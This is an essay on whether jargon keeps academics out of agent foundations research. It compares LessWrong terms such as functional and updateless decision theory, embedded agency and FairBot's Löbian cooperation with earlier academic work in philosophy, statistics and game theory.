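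Some of the best criticism of Sabien's essay is in its comments. One reader found that once somebody names a pattern, it becomes much harder to look at the subject without presupposing the name. Another disliked a post's division of curiosity into "open" and "active", but for about a month couldn't think about curiosity in any other way. A small group that learned the same concepts from the same essays could share this kind of blind spot, and an outsider with other words for the problem would be well placed to notice it.

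### Better jargon instead of less of it

In a discussion of people who bluff with technical language, one LessWrong moderator worried about readers "invisibly bouncing off" the community because of its jargon, but thought the jargon important enough to improve, along with the tools around it, rather than cut down. Another had thought jargon was basically good, partly because it kept out casual outsiders and made the group harder to hijack, but became less sure after reading about the bluffing. This moderator thought insiders could still talk quickly among themselves, but that more of them should practise explaining their ideas to laypeople.

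The team's glossary tool, JargonBot, followed the same policy. The team launched it as an experiment in 2024. A language model read an author's draft, picked out terms that readers might not know and drafted an explanation of each. The author could approve or edit the explanations, and readers could then see one by hovering over the term. The staff member who announced the tool hoped it would make it easier to reward "dense, technical work" on the site. Posts that are easier to read get read more, so the team was more likely to select them for its mailing list of 30,000 people.

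A team member expected JargonBot to be a "game changer", according to *Is there a big dictionary somewhere with all your jargon*. Another user there replied that getting the gist of a concept quickly doesn't mean understanding it. Some of the team were also lukewarm about the tool because they already asked language models about unfamiliar words. Models have improved a lot since then, and can now give a decent explanation of most terms in seconds. The vocabulary is therefore less of an obstacle than it was, at least for academics who have decided to keep reading.

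The announcement also slightly weakens the claim that insiders share a language. Its demonstration used Kosoy's post, and a footnote warned that nobody had yet checked the definition with Kosoy and that it might be wrong. The same staff member needed five to ten hours to understand an important technical post well enough to recommend it properly, and gave "WTF is Infrabayesianism for, again?" as an example of a question that better tools might help answer. Evidently only a few specialists fully understand the exact language of agent foundations, even among the forum's regular users.

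### What the defence needs to be true

A shared language makes fast, exact work possible only if its terms are exact, and only some of these are. The cartesian framework reduces to two conditions that a reader can check, and a logical inductor, the reasoner in Garrabrant and colleagues' theory, has a mathematical definition. "Sharp left turn" has no comparably exact definition. The University of Stirling's *Jargon*, a guide for behavioural scientists, separates jargon that names a concept with no other name, such as "loss aversion", from jargon that replaces a better-known expression and mainly reinforces an identity. The argument from speed and precision supports only the first kind. It doesn't justify the startup slang in the journal announcement or any coined term that merely renames an established idea.

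Insiders also have to use the terms in the same way. One commenter on Sabien's essay complained that LessWrong users apply "goodhart" to a very diverse set of mistakes, and that once such a word is established, naming a similar but distinct idea takes a lot of work. Everyday use was loose even though Manheim's preprint already existed. A mathematical definition protects better against loose use, because people who disagree about a term can check it. But much of the discussion about why a theorem matters or what it implies for real machines uses words with no such definition.

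The last condition concerns the people who leave. Another commenter on Sabien's essay suggested that newcomers who won't make an effort with the local jargon may be less likely to contribute anything useful, but still saw losing them as a real drawback. The commenter also had the impression, while admitting to having no data, that communities with many invented words are often unhealthy, perhaps because the words put off critics. A third person, who at first had felt not clever enough for the site, thought that high standards need high barriers but that the language had probably driven away many very capable people.

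Willingness to learn a vocabulary is a poor test of ability, because it partly measures how much somebody already cares about the subject, and a good logician has plenty of other problems to work on. The case for a shared language still holds if the gain exceeds the loss. The three agent foundations groups and Resolution's team have about thirteen people between them. If the shared language makes each of them a fifth more productive, the gain equals 2.6 extra researchers, and keeping away three equally good researchers would cancel it. Specialists could keep most of the gain and drive away fewer researchers if they used the terms among themselves and somebody else translated the results, as Byrnes did for neuroscientists.

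## The case that language is a minor obstacle

People who think language is a minor obstacle believe that most academics would have stayed away even if everybody in agent foundations had written in plain English and textbook terms from the beginning. In their view, some would have doubted that the problems were well posed or had much to do with real AI systems. Others would have seen no career in the work, distrusted the community's other beliefs, or known nobody who could bring them in. Several people who give these explanations know the vocabulary well.

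### A reader who knew the language

In *Agent foundations*, Altair (2025) tries to explain why many people don't "get" the field. He thinks they expect either a science or a branch of mathematics. Scientists look for theories that fit their observations and then test the predictions, while mathematicians derive theorems from axioms that needn't describe anything real. Altair wants to understand something in the real world, but he does it by reading mathematics books and trying to prove theorems, and he isn't yet sure which mathematical objects to study.

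People often ask him what experiments he plans, which he finds as odd as being asked why he hasn't soldered a prototype. He wrote in August 2025 that he couldn't experiment on powerful agents because they didn't exist, and that existing AI models didn't show the behaviour he wanted to explain. He thinks researchers already have enough facts about agents and need to understand them better. He compares the field to computer science, where people worked out much of the theory of quantum computing before anyone built a quantum computer.

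The highest-rated comment on the essay came from an anonymous, self-described outsider who doesn't work on AI safety but had evidently read many of the field's posts. The essay left this reader "deeply unsatisfied", as had virtually every other LessWrong post that tries to explain agent foundations. Because those posts have many authors, who write in different styles and appeal to different kinds of evidence, the commenter blamed the subject itself, adding in a footnote that it's hard to explain why agent foundations makes sense because it doesn't.

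This is a decent argument against blaming any one writer's style. But the writers mostly belong to the same community, so their explanations may have more in common than the commenter thought. A logician who had never read LessWrong might explain the work quite differently.

Most of the commenter's objections concern content. Without experiments, nobody can tell a mathematical model that captures agency from the many elegant ones that don't. People remember the pure mathematics that later turned out to be useful and forget the much larger amount that never did. A theory of agents should explain something about humans and current AI models, which researchers can study now. Computation may be unusually easy to define exactly, so its history may be a poor guide to agency. A textbook on agent foundations would face the same objections, probably from more people.

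Two complaints were partly about explanation. The commenter took Altair to mean that he could never check a theory. Altair replied that by "experiments" he had meant things like running machine learning code. He said he constantly worried about whether his assumptions matched reality, but after more than three years he had no theory definite enough to test. The commenter also couldn't see from the essay how the work would reduce the danger from AI. Altair said that reducing this danger was the work's entire purpose. The commenter believed him, but said the essay hadn't made the connection clear. A glossary wouldn't have prevented the first misunderstanding, because nobody would think to define "experiments".

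Elsewhere in the thread, further explanation had mixed results. Nate Showell compared agent foundations to string theory, saying that researchers in both fields choose subjects that nobody can test. Altair called this a misconception and said he wants a theory that makes testable predictions about current and near-future systems. Showell then asked for examples. Mateusz Bagiński had also wanted experiments, but said Altair's comparison with computer science made the case for working without them "click".

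Part of that comparison is probably wrong. Altair had written that Alan Turing developed the theory of computation so that people could build better computers. Two commenters doubted this, and one recalled from Andrew Hodges's biography that Turing was trying to solve a problem in pure mathematics posed by David Hilbert. A logician might well notice the mistake and trust the rest of the essay less.

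### Contact with real AI systems

The university talk on agent foundations in Tokyo ended with a part called "Does any of this matter?" The lecturer had the impression that the field hadn't caught up with deep learning, the method behind current AI models. Most of its research programmes dated from around 2014 and concerned idealized agents like AIXI. They proceeded fairly independently, and when one made progress, the others had no good way to build on it.

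The lecturer pointed out that researchers developed these theories to apply to any agent, so they should be able to apply them to language models. For example, they could ask whether ChatGPT uses logical induction or functional decision theory internally, or whether Gemini updates its beliefs as an infra-Bayesian reasoner would. In the papers the lecturer had seen, researchers mostly just asked the models questions, such as how they would choose in Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in which somebody has already predicted the choice and set the rewards accordingly. That doesn't require a mathematical theory of agency. The lecturer would have been excited by either a successful application or a good explanation of why the mathematics doesn't help.

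Cole Wyeth offered a partial counterexample in the comments on Altair's essay. Solomonoff induction is an ideal method of prediction that considers every pattern a computer could generate and gives more weight to patterns that shorter programs can generate. Wyeth had predicted that language models would do reasonably well at predicting sequences drawn according to those weights, without extra training, and they apparently do. The prediction came from thinking in the style of agent foundations, though Wyeth called the link very loose.

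In reply to the general complaint about the field, one defender argued that nobody can run experiments on superintelligence before it exists, so researchers need theories that apply beyond current systems. Another commenter answered that current models still provide evidence about the kind of superintelligence people are likely to build. Better writing wouldn't settle this disagreement, which is about how closely future AI will resemble present AI.

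*Agent foundations paradigmatizing in math and science*, a reply to Altair from November 2025, defends thought experiments as a quick, low-effort way to search for good definitions. Its author considers experience with machine learning relevant, but says the field doesn't study machine learning. The author then suggests that "agents" may be the wrong concept and proposes "Outcome Influencing Systems" instead. An academic who doubted the method would still doubt it after reading the reply, and would have another coined term to learn.

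Someone who accepts all of the theory's aims may still not think that working on it is the best use of their time. Altair wrote in *My research agenda in agent foundations* that one more person would do more good by helping to slow down AI development. He continues to work on theory because he thinks he is comparatively good at it. An academic could understand his whole agenda, agree with that ranking and work on something else.

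### Careers and introductions

In the 2023 dialogue *What's next for the field of Agent Foundations?*, three researchers discussed how to attract established academics. One thought that ideas would convince academics and money wouldn't. Academics have spent years developing particular skills, so they want a problem that looks tractable, interesting and open to the methods they already know. This suggests a salary alone wouldn't bring in many logicians who thought the problems hopeless.

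Professional credit still matters to academics who like the problems. One participant complained that there was no good introduction making a common-sense case for studying agency to reduce the risks from AI, especially one with the marks of legitimacy that would help an academic justify a project. In *Proceedings of ILIAD* (2025), the editors of a new journal for papers from an alignment conference in Berkeley wrote that abstract, long-term alignment research still had no good home in traditional journals and conferences. Even an academic who understood such work would therefore have had few places to publish it. The new journal had just published nine papers from the 2024 conference, more than eight months after it took place.

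The participants in the dialogue expected recruiting through people they knew to be much easier than persuading strangers. They thought someone would have to approach senior academics individually, starting with those who already worked on a closely related subject or knew people in alignment. One participant suggested that junior alignment researchers work as assistants to experts in subjects such as information theory, so that the two could look for a connection together. The assistant could explain things LessWrong readers take for granted, such as that a trained model won't necessarily pursue the goal its training rewarded. The expert would then get the missing background from a colleague and might never need a better-written post.

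People without such contacts also have a harder time joining the online discussion as full members. According to Transformer, a researcher must earn "significant trust" from existing members to join the Alignment Forum, for example by posting a lot of good alignment work on LessWrong. Someone who writes clear papers elsewhere may still lack that trust.

### Distrust that outlasts the jargon

Dylan Hadfield-Menell, an academic who works on AI safety, got through the jargon but later kept his distance from the community. He had helped develop cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a mathematical model in which a machine helps a person without knowing exactly what the person wants. In a heated Twitter exchange, reprinted in *Arguing about LessWrong's engagement with external academic*, he said he had dug through a "weird jargon-y literature" and done careful work, which the community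 then rejected almost without thought. He saw no use in arguing with "pseudo-religious beliefs".

Hadfield-Menell also described an economist who published a paper on alignment and then posted about it on LessWrong. The paper derived a conclusion from certain assumptions, and commenters kept objecting that the assumptions were false. The economist asked him what the point of engaging was. As far as Hadfield-Menell knows, the economist never worked on alignment again.

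Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, disputed both accounts. Hadfield-Menell wouldn't identify the economist, so Habryka couldn't check the story and guessed that it was misleading. LessWrong had more than 100 posts and 500 comments on CIRL, and Habryka had spent over 50 hours on CIRL himself. He also objected that Hadfield-Menell had never explained his view on the site, while Hadfield-Menell's coauthor Stuart Russell had publicly promoted CIRL as much closer to a solution. Lawrence Chan, who had worked at Russell's research centre, thought the centre had communicated poorly but that MIRI had also read the work uncharitably.

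Habryka's figures show that people on LessWrong paid attention to CIRL, but not that they understood it. Hadfield-Menell has no data for his guess that at least four in five trained researchers have experiences like his. His own case is still informative, because the jargon slowed him down and the reception put him off. CIRL is related to agent foundations, and a decision theorist could easily get the same reception.

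Other academics may distrust the community because of what else appears on its site. Transformer mentions posts about transhumanism and "techno-eugenics", and the claim that AIs might base decisions on what other, imagined AIs would do. Reasoning about what others would do is ordinary game theory, but readers who have just seen a post on eugenics may be less willing to interpret the claim charitably.

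People in the field are also suspicious of academics. One participant in the 2023 dialogue wanted academic recruits to be "alignmentpilled", to believe that theory is necessary, and to accept that large language models are important. Although "alignmentpilled" is slang, all three requirements are about beliefs, and a recruit could know every term in the field without meeting any of them.

### Thirteen complaints

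The ILIAD editors listed criticisms that some traditional academics and some alignment researchers make of each other's work. They saw substantial truth in many of these criticisms but thought people often aimed them at the wrong targets.

| Subject of complaint | Academics about alignment research | Alignment researchers about academic work |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | None | None |
| Scholarship | Reinvents the wheel; neglects academic literature; fails to engage with the strongest criticism | None |
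| Method | Sloppy or unsophisticated | Too slow; incremental; can't abandon failed approaches |
| Attitude | Hubris; ignores valuable academic norms | Won't confront the hard problems; credentialist; reluctant to criticise misleading work publicly; fetishises the trappings of academia |

Sorted this way, three complaints concern scholarship, four concern method and six concern attitude. None is directly about wording. An author could address all the scholarship complaints by reading more academic work, citing it and answering its objections, without changing any technical terms.

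A few of the complaints could be partly about language. "Sloppy" might include using words loosely, and academic norms include defining one's terms. Giving an old idea a new name may also make the earlier literature harder to find. The lists are also the editors' impressions, and probably leave out academics who gave up early because of the jargon.

### When readers can't judge the content

People who blame the language can reply that these other causes depend on it. A mathematician who can't follow a proof can't tell whether the problem is well posed, so they have to rely more on the author's reputation. One LessWrong commenter defended academics who ignore the forum, arguing that they don't have time to work out everything a blog post leaves unsaid, so they use journal publication as a first filter. Another commenter worried that people inside the community also rely too much on personality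 and celebrity, because the forum has no established standards of rigour.

Misunderstandings can then look like disagreements about substance. Hadfield-Menell said that CIRL was a language for analysing possible solutions, and that any academic past the first year of a PhD would know this from the word "framework". Many LessWrong readers misunderstood the term, treated CIRL as a proposed solution, and attacked it for not solving the problem.

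An invented example shows how the causes combine. Suppose 100 suitable academics come across the work. Half can follow it, a tenth of those find it worthwhile, and a fifth of those are able to join, which gives one recruit. If everyone could follow the work, there would be two. If instead half of those who followed it found it worthwhile, there would be five. Both changes together would give ten. With these numbers, language is the smaller obstacle, but fixing it doubles the benefit of fixing anything else. Language would matter more if fewer than half could follow the work, which could easily be true of agent foundations.

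### What each explanation predicts

Rewriting the same work in academic terms would have different effects depending on why academics stay away. If the vocabulary is the main barrier, more readers should finish the work and be able to summarise its claims correctly. Their objections should shift from "I can't follow this" to particular steps in the argument, and some should start working on the problems. If academics mainly doubt that the problems are worth working on, they should understand the new version better but still decline to work on them. Some may decline more firmly, because they can now say exactly what they reject.

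If career credit is the main obstacle, a clearer forum post should gain readers but few collaborators. The same text should do better in a journal that hiring committees respect, and grants should help even without rewriting. If distrust is the main obstacle, a paper should do better when referees don't know who wrote it, and worse when it links to LessWrong.

If recruitment depends on knowing someone in the field, sending the rewritten paper to strangers should achieve little, and most new contributors should have known someone in the field before they joined. In the comments on *Publish or perish*, Byrnes expected interested machine learning researchers to pick up the jargon gradually. If so, rewriting should mostly help people join sooner and not greatly increase the number who eventually join.

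These predictions would be hard to test separately. Researchers who translate a forum post into academic terms often also submit it to a journal, cite the earlier literature and find a university coauthor. If academics then take up the work, any of those changes could be the reason. A failure would be easier to interpret, because it would mean clearer terms weren't enough even with the other changes.

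## Do the special terms name new ideas or rename old ones?

Researchers can translate a forum post into academic terms only if academics already have terms for its ideas. If "updateless" just renamed an idea philosophers already discussed, the community could drop the word and lose nothing. If the word has no academic equivalent, outsiders will have to learn it or a better one. Many terms fall between these cases. They name an altered version of an old idea, and readers can easily miss the alteration.

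### Logical uncertainty

"Logical uncertainty" means being unsure about a statement that calculation or proof could settle, such as the claim that a distant digit of pi is a 7. Philosophers usually approach it through "logical omniscience", the unrealistic assumption that a reasoner knows everything that follows from what they believe. In 1967, Ian Hacking suggested relaxing this assumption by counting something as possible for a person as long as that person didn't know it was false, even if a better mathematician could prove it false.

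Daniel Garber went further in 1983 while working on a puzzle about scientific evidence. By 1915, astronomers had known for decades that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly more than Newton's theory allows, yet this fact still supported Einstein's new theory of gravity. Garber argued that the support came from physicists learning that Einstein's theory implied the shift. He therefore gave "theory T implies fact E" its own probability, which could lie between 0 and 1 until somebody did the calculation.

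This is logical uncertainty under another name. Wei Dai's 2009 LessWrong post *Towards a New Decision Theory* called it an open problem and got around it by assuming that an agent has a "mathematical intuition subroutine". The post didn't mention any philosophers who had worked on the problem. By 2017 people in the field knew of the connection, and *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017) cited Garber in the same list as Demski.

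The term therefore renames an old problem, but Garrabrant and colleagues' theory of logical induction is new. Garber showed that someone could hold such probabilities consistently. Garrabrant and colleagues gave an algorithm that calculates them for every statement in a formal language and keeps improving them.

### Functional decision theory

Functional decision theory is an answer to Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, an agent sees a transparent box, A, that holds $1,000, and an opaque box, B, that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take both boxes or only B. Earlier, a predictor who is right 99% of the time put the million in B only if she expected the agent to leave A behind.

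Philosophers mostly argue over two theories. Evidential decision theory recommends the act that would be the best news. An agent who takes only B has probably found the million, and one who takes both probably hasn't:

Only B: 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000

Both: 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000

Causal decision theory counts only what the act can bring about. The million is already in B or it isn't, with some probability q that the choice can't change:

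Only B: q × $1,000,000

Both: q × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Taking both is better by $1,000 whatever q is. But the predictor foresees this reasoning, so people who follow it nearly always find B empty.

Yudkowsky and Soares also recommend taking only B, but for a different reason. The predictor used an accurate model of the agent's reasoning to work out what the agent would do. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent and the model to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. If one correctly shows 7336 for 6288 + 1048, the other will too, although neither affects the other. They coined "subjunctive dependence" for this link. A functional decision theorist asks which output of the decision procedure would have the best results, given that the predictor's model produces the same output.

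All three theories tell an agent to choose the act a with the highest expected utility:

EU(a) = Σ P(a ↪ o) × U(o)

Here U(o) is the value of an outcome o, and P(a ↪ o) is the probability of that outcome if the agent does a. The theories differ on what "if" means. Evidential theorists take it to mean learning that the agent does a, and causal theorists take it to mean making the agent do a while holding the past fixed. Functional theorists take it to mean supposing that the agent's decision procedure outputs a everywhere that procedure is run or modeled.

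The theories also differ on three other problems. In the smoking lesion problem, a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer, and smoking itself does no harm. In Parfit's hitchhiker problem, a driver who is very good at detecting lies will rescue someone from the desert only if that person will pay her $1,000 in the city. The transparent Newcomb problem is the original with two see-through boxes, and the table covers the case where the agent can see the million.

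| Problem | Causal | Evidential | Functional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Take both | Take only B | Take only B |
| Smoking lesion | Smoke | Don't smoke | Smoke |
| Parfit's hitchhiker, once in the city | Don't pay | Don't pay | Pay |
| Transparent Newcomb | Take both | Take both | Take only B |

David Gauthier's "constrained maximiser", from 1986, is an older attempt to get results similar to those of functional decision theory. Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, states the idea as a rule that an agent should carry out a plan if following it maximizes expected utility at some earlier time. In Newcomb's problem, the rule recommends taking only box B if the earlier time is before the prediction, and both boxes if it is afterwards. Gauthier's rule doesn't specify which time to use. Functional decision theory doesn't need to, because it concerns the output of a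 procedure rather than when a plan was made.

Wolfgang Spohn came closer when, starting in 2003, he added points to the causal diagram of Newcomb's problem to represent the agent's process of deciding, and considered changes to those points instead of to the act itself. Yudkowsky did nearly the same thing in his "timeless decision theory" of 2009 and 2010, a forerunner of functional decision theory, apparently without knowing of Spohn's work. But Spohn presented his theory as a version of causal decision theory, while Yudkowsky and Soares allow subjunctive dependence with no causal connection, for example between calculators that humans and aliens built independently.

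Yudkowsky and Soares named Spohn, Gauthier and several others as having explored similar ideas, and claimed only to have found a single simple rule. *Cheating Death in Damascus*, which Soares wrote with the philosopher Benjamin Levinstein, also credits Spohn and Gauthier. Functional decision theory alters existing ideas enough to deserve its own name. It also depends on what philosophers already called "counterpossible" reasoning, which asks what would follow if something logically impossible were true. Yudkowsky and Soares used that word and admitted that their theory's main drawback was the lack of a satisfactory account of such reasoning. Philosophers have other objections, which Schwarz set out in *On Functional Decision Theory* after refereeing their paper for a journal.

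### Updateless decision theory

According to LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory*, an updateless agent follows the policy that is best given the beliefs it had before observing anything. A policy specifies what to do after each possible observation.

The standard example is called counterfactual mugging. Somebody trustworthy tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, they ask the agent for $100. If it lands tails, they pay the agent $10,000, but only if they predict that the agent would have paid on heads. The coin lands heads. Paying now is a pure loss, but before the toss the policy of paying was worth

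0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950

so an updateless agent pays.

Edward McClennen's "resolute choice", from 1990, resembles this idea, but Greene points out that it requires an actual resolution. A resolute chooser resolves to follow a plan and later does so even if another act has become more attractive. Resolute choosers who heard about the game before the toss could therefore resolve to pay, and then pay. But an agent who first hears of the game after the coin has landed heads never made a resolution, and would keep the $100.

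McClennen's justification is different too. According to *McClennen on Resolute Choice*, a plan must be defensible both when the agent makes it and when the agent acts on it. An agent who has just seen heads has nothing to gain from paying, so the plan to pay seems indefensible at that point. Updateless decision theory requires only that the plan be defensible when the agent makes it, so "updateless" isn't simply a new name for "resolute".

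It has a closer match in Christopher Meacham's "cohesive decision theory", from 2010. Meacham's agents choose a "comprehensive strategy", which specifies an act for every decision problem, from the point of view of their initial beliefs. As Greene presents it, the value of a strategy S is

CoEU(S) = Σ ic(w : S) × u(w)

where ic(w : S) is the initial probability of the possible world w given the strategy, and u(w) is how good that world is. If one replaces "comprehensive strategy" with "policy" and "initial beliefs" with "prior", this is almost exactly the LessWrong definition. The main difference is in the colon. Meacham left open whether the connection between strategy and world is causal or evidential. Dai treated the agent as a program and asked what would follow, by logic as well as by physical causes, from its producing one output instead of another.

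Dai's post appeared on 13 August 2009, according to the *Timeline of decision theory*, and Meacham's article came out the next year, so Dai and Meacham probably arrived at the idea independently. Dai's original version was also less like Meacham's, because it chose each action separately. In LessWrong's example of the problem this caused, an agent sees the result of a coin toss and chooses between $10 and $20, but gets nothing if a simulation of the same agent seeing the opposite result chooses differently. An agent choosing one action at a time might take $10 because it expects the simulation to take $10. Dai corrected this by making the agent choose a whole policy, and the best policy is to take $20 either way.

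People have also introduced the term in different ways. The older LessWrong wiki page *Updateless decision theory* presents it as a way to treat the agent as part of the world. The current page presents it as a solution to dynamic inconsistency, the economists' term for a conflict between what someone wants now and what they will want later. An economist would find the current page much easier to start with.

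In *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, Elias Schmied proposes a friendlier name for the approach. Schmied describes it as something like cooperating with one's past self, and expects this to make its advice easier to accept for people who find it absurd. The new name may help, but it also makes the theory seem closer to McClennen's. The agent in counterfactual mugging hasn't committed to anything, so a reader who pictures a promise will miss the most controversial part of the theory.

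### Embedded agency

Demski and Garrabrant use "embedded agency" to describe an agent that is part of the world it reasons about. The Cartesian framework assumes that the agent is separate from that world. A real agent is smaller than its world and can't hold a complete model of it, so the hypotheses it considers usually won't include the true description of the world.

Statisticians call this misspecification. A Bayesian learner starts with a probability for each hypothesis on a list and raises the probability of those that predict the data well. Robert Berk showed in 1966 that when the truth isn't on the list, the probability tends to concentrate on the hypotheses closest to the truth, by a particular mathematical measure.

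For example, suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time, but a learner considers only two hypotheses, 50% and 90%, and thinks them equally likely. After 12 heads in 20 tosses, the odds in favour of 50% are

0.5²⁰ ÷ (0.9¹² × 0.1⁸) ≈ 338 to 1

The learner is now almost certain of something false. Game theorists had a related worry about players who learn to predict one another. In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer assumed that each player's beliefs contain a "grain of truth", meaning that each player assigns the other players' real strategies a probability above zero.

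A statistician can often reduce misspecification by adding hypotheses. An embedded agent can't keep adding them until they include the whole truth, because the world contains the agent, and it would need enough computing power to work out everything, including its own thinking. Self-description alone doesn't explain the difficulty, since logicians have long known how to write a program that refers to its own complete text. The programs in the next example depend on this technique.

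Embedded agency also covers decision theory, trust in successors, and parts of an agent that work against the whole. No academic term includes all of these. The name is useful for claiming that the problems have a common source, but it's a poor choice for discussing only learning with a faulty list of hypotheses. Statisticians already call that misspecification and have been proving theorems about it for decades.

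### Programs that read each other's code

The best-documented overlap concerns the Prisoner's Dilemma. Caspar Oesterheld, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, describes a simple version in *49 - Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (Filan, 2026). Each of two players either cooperates by giving the other $3 or defects by taking $1 for themselves.

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
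|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | You get $3, they get $3 | You get $0, they get $4 |
| You defect | You get $4, they get $0 | You get $1, they get $1 |

Defecting earns you $1 more whatever the other player does. Two players who reason this way get $1 each, although they could have had $3 each.

Now suppose each player submits a computer program to play for them, and each program can read the other's code before choosing. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) considers a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and otherwise defects. If both players submit it, both cooperate, and neither can gain by switching alone. If one player switches to any other program, the texts no longer match, so the remaining copy defects and the player who switched gets at most $1.

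Tennenholtz defined a program equilibrium as a set of programs from which no player can gain by switching alone. In symbols, programs p₁, …, pₙ are a program equilibrium if, for every player i and every alternative program p′ᵢ,

Uᵢ(p₁, …, p′ᵢ, …, pₙ) ≤ Uᵢ(p₁, …, pₙ)

where Uᵢ is player i's expected payoff. This is an ordinary Nash equilibrium of the game in which people choose programs.

Tennenholtz also proved, much more generally, that programs can sustain any achievable payoffs that give every player at least as much as they would get if all the others tried to hold them down. In the $3 game that minimum is $1. In Oesterheld's example of such an equilibrium, one player always cooperates and the other cooperates only 60% of the time. The first player gets 0.6 × $3 = $1.80 on average and the second gets $3 + 0.4 × $1 = $3.40. The first player accepts this because if they changed their strategy,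 the second would always defect and leave them with at most $1.

The weakness is the comparison of texts. Two otherwise identical programs will defect against each other if one contains an extra space, or if one is written as "if the texts differ, defect, otherwise cooperate" and the other as "if they match, cooperate, otherwise defect". The players would have to agree on the exact code beforehand.

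Barasz, Christiano and colleagues offered a solution in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014). Their group included Yudkowsky and others connected with MIRI. They studied FairBot, a program that cooperates if and only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. FairBot looks for proofs in Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Because logicians can encode programs and proofs as numbers, these axioms can also settle many questions about what programs do.

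It isn't obvious what FairBot does when it meets a copy of itself. A program that ran its opponent to see what happened would never finish, because the opponent would be running it in turn. FairBot instead looks for a proof that its opponent cooperates, and at first either outcome looks consistent, because both copies cooperate if such a proof exists and defect if none does.

Let P be the statement "FairBot cooperates with its copy", and let □P be the statement "Peano arithmetic contains a proof of P". The box turns a statement into a claim about its provability, which is different from a claim that it's true. FairBot cooperates exactly when it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates, and its opponent is itself, so

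P ↔ □P

Peano arithmetic can prove this just from FairBot's code. The result then follows from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955:

If Peano arithmetic proves □P → P, then it proves P.

The condition □P → P means that if P is provable, then P is true. By Löb's theorem, arithmetic can prove this only for statements it can already prove, though it sounds like it should be provable for every statement. FairBot meets the condition in an unusual way, because its code makes P true whenever P is provable.

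The proof of the theorem uses a sentence L that refers to its own provability. Given that arithmetic proves □P → P, it can also prove each of these lines:

1. L ↔ (□L → P). Logicians can construct a sentence L for which this holds.
2. □L → □(□L → P). By line 1, a proof of L would give a proof of "□L → P".
3. □L → (□□L → □P). If arithmetic proves an implication and its first half, it proves the second half.
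4. □L → □□L. If a proof of L exists, arithmetic can check it and so prove that it exists.
5. □L → □P. This combines lines 3 and 4.
6. □L → P. This combines line 5 with □P → P.
7. L. By line 1, line 6 is equivalent to L.
8. □L. Line 7 has just proved L.
9. P. This combines lines 6 and 8.

So a proof that FairBot cooperates with its copy exists. Each copy finds it, and they cooperate.

This version uses identical copies, which Tennenholtz's program could already handle. Barasz and colleagues gave another that doesn't. Let A mean that one FairBot cooperates with a differently written FairBot, and let B mean that the other cooperates in return. The two programs' code gives □A → B and □B → A. If arithmetic proves "A and B", it proves each of them, so both programs cooperate:

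□(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B)

By Löb's theorem, arithmetic proves A ∧ B. Extra spaces no longer matter, and the programs can even be written in different programming languages. FairBot also never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it, as long as Peano arithmetic proves only true statements.

FairBot's flaw is that it cooperates with a program that always cooperates, although it could safely defect and take the extra $1. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which also requires a proof that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects before it cooperates. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot but defects against programs that always cooperate.

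FairBot as they defined it also searches through infinitely many possible proofs. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016), by Andrew Critch, gives a version of Löb's theorem for programs that only check proofs up to a certain length. Two such programs can still cooperate if their limits are high enough, even if the limits differ. Even so, Oesterheld doubts that people could prove much about the programs they would actually want to use. In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer instead study programs that run each other and that treat two opponents the same if they act the same.

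The setting is an old academic idea, and the simple program that cooperates with its own copies is older than Tennenholtz's paper. But cooperation through Löb's theorem is new. Barasz and colleagues credited it to Vladimir Slepnev, who had proved in an unpublished draft that FairBot cooperates with itself.

Oesterheld wondered how anybody had thought of connecting such a fairly obscure theorem with the Prisoner's Dilemma. Daniel Filan, who interviewed him, suspected that people already had it in mind from work on whether a program can trust its successor, where the theorem is an obstacle. Filan remembered years in Berkeley when somebody would explain it every couple of weeks. None of the authors has confirmed this account to him, but it's a plausible example of what defenders of a shared language mean. Game theorists had known the setting for decades, but the people who found the new result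 belonged to a small group that kept discussing an unusual theorem.

### Familiar words with unfamiliar meanings

Barasz and colleagues give several ordinary words special meanings. In their proofs, an "agent" is a formula of arithmetic with a gap in it, and its "source code" is the number that encodes the formula. The agent "cooperates" if the formula is true when the opponent's number fills the gap. Barasz and colleagues explain these meanings and jokingly call their change from programs to formulas a "bait-and-switch".

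FairBot has no preferences and does not use the payoffs, though an economist who skipped the explanation might assume that an agent has preferences and acts on them. "Cooperate" and "defect" are only labels in the program. Oesterheld explained that if somebody swapped the labels, two copies would prove that they both defect, and then do so. The programmer has to make sure that the program searches for a proof of the good outcome.

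"Rational" causes more trouble because philosophers also use the word and care a great deal about its meaning. Yudkowsky and Soares wrote that they preferred to reserve it for decision procedures that the best theory of choice would endorse. Causal decision theorists usually apply it to a single act in the agent's actual situation.

Greene explains the difference by imagining experiments on Newcomb's problem. An experimenter who changes only the act, with the contents of B fixed, will find that taking both boxes always earns $1,000 more. An experimenter who changes the agent's decision theory before the prediction will find that agents who take only B usually end up far richer. Two philosophers could agree on both results and still disagree about whether taking only B is "rational". Greene thinks people who consider only acts will probably be baffled by the many intelligent people who would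 leave $1,000 behind in the transparent version. The philosopher Frank Arntzenius called such people "insane". The two sides still have a real dispute about which experiment should guide a choice, but they can't begin to settle it until they notice they are asking different questions.

Yudkowsky and Soares call a decision problem "unfair" if it rewards or punishes agents for their decision procedure itself rather than for what they do or are predicted to do. Greene makes almost the same distinction but calls the acceptable problems "theory-extensional". Here the academic chose the less familiar term, which is less likely to mislead because readers can't interpret it using their own sense of fairness.

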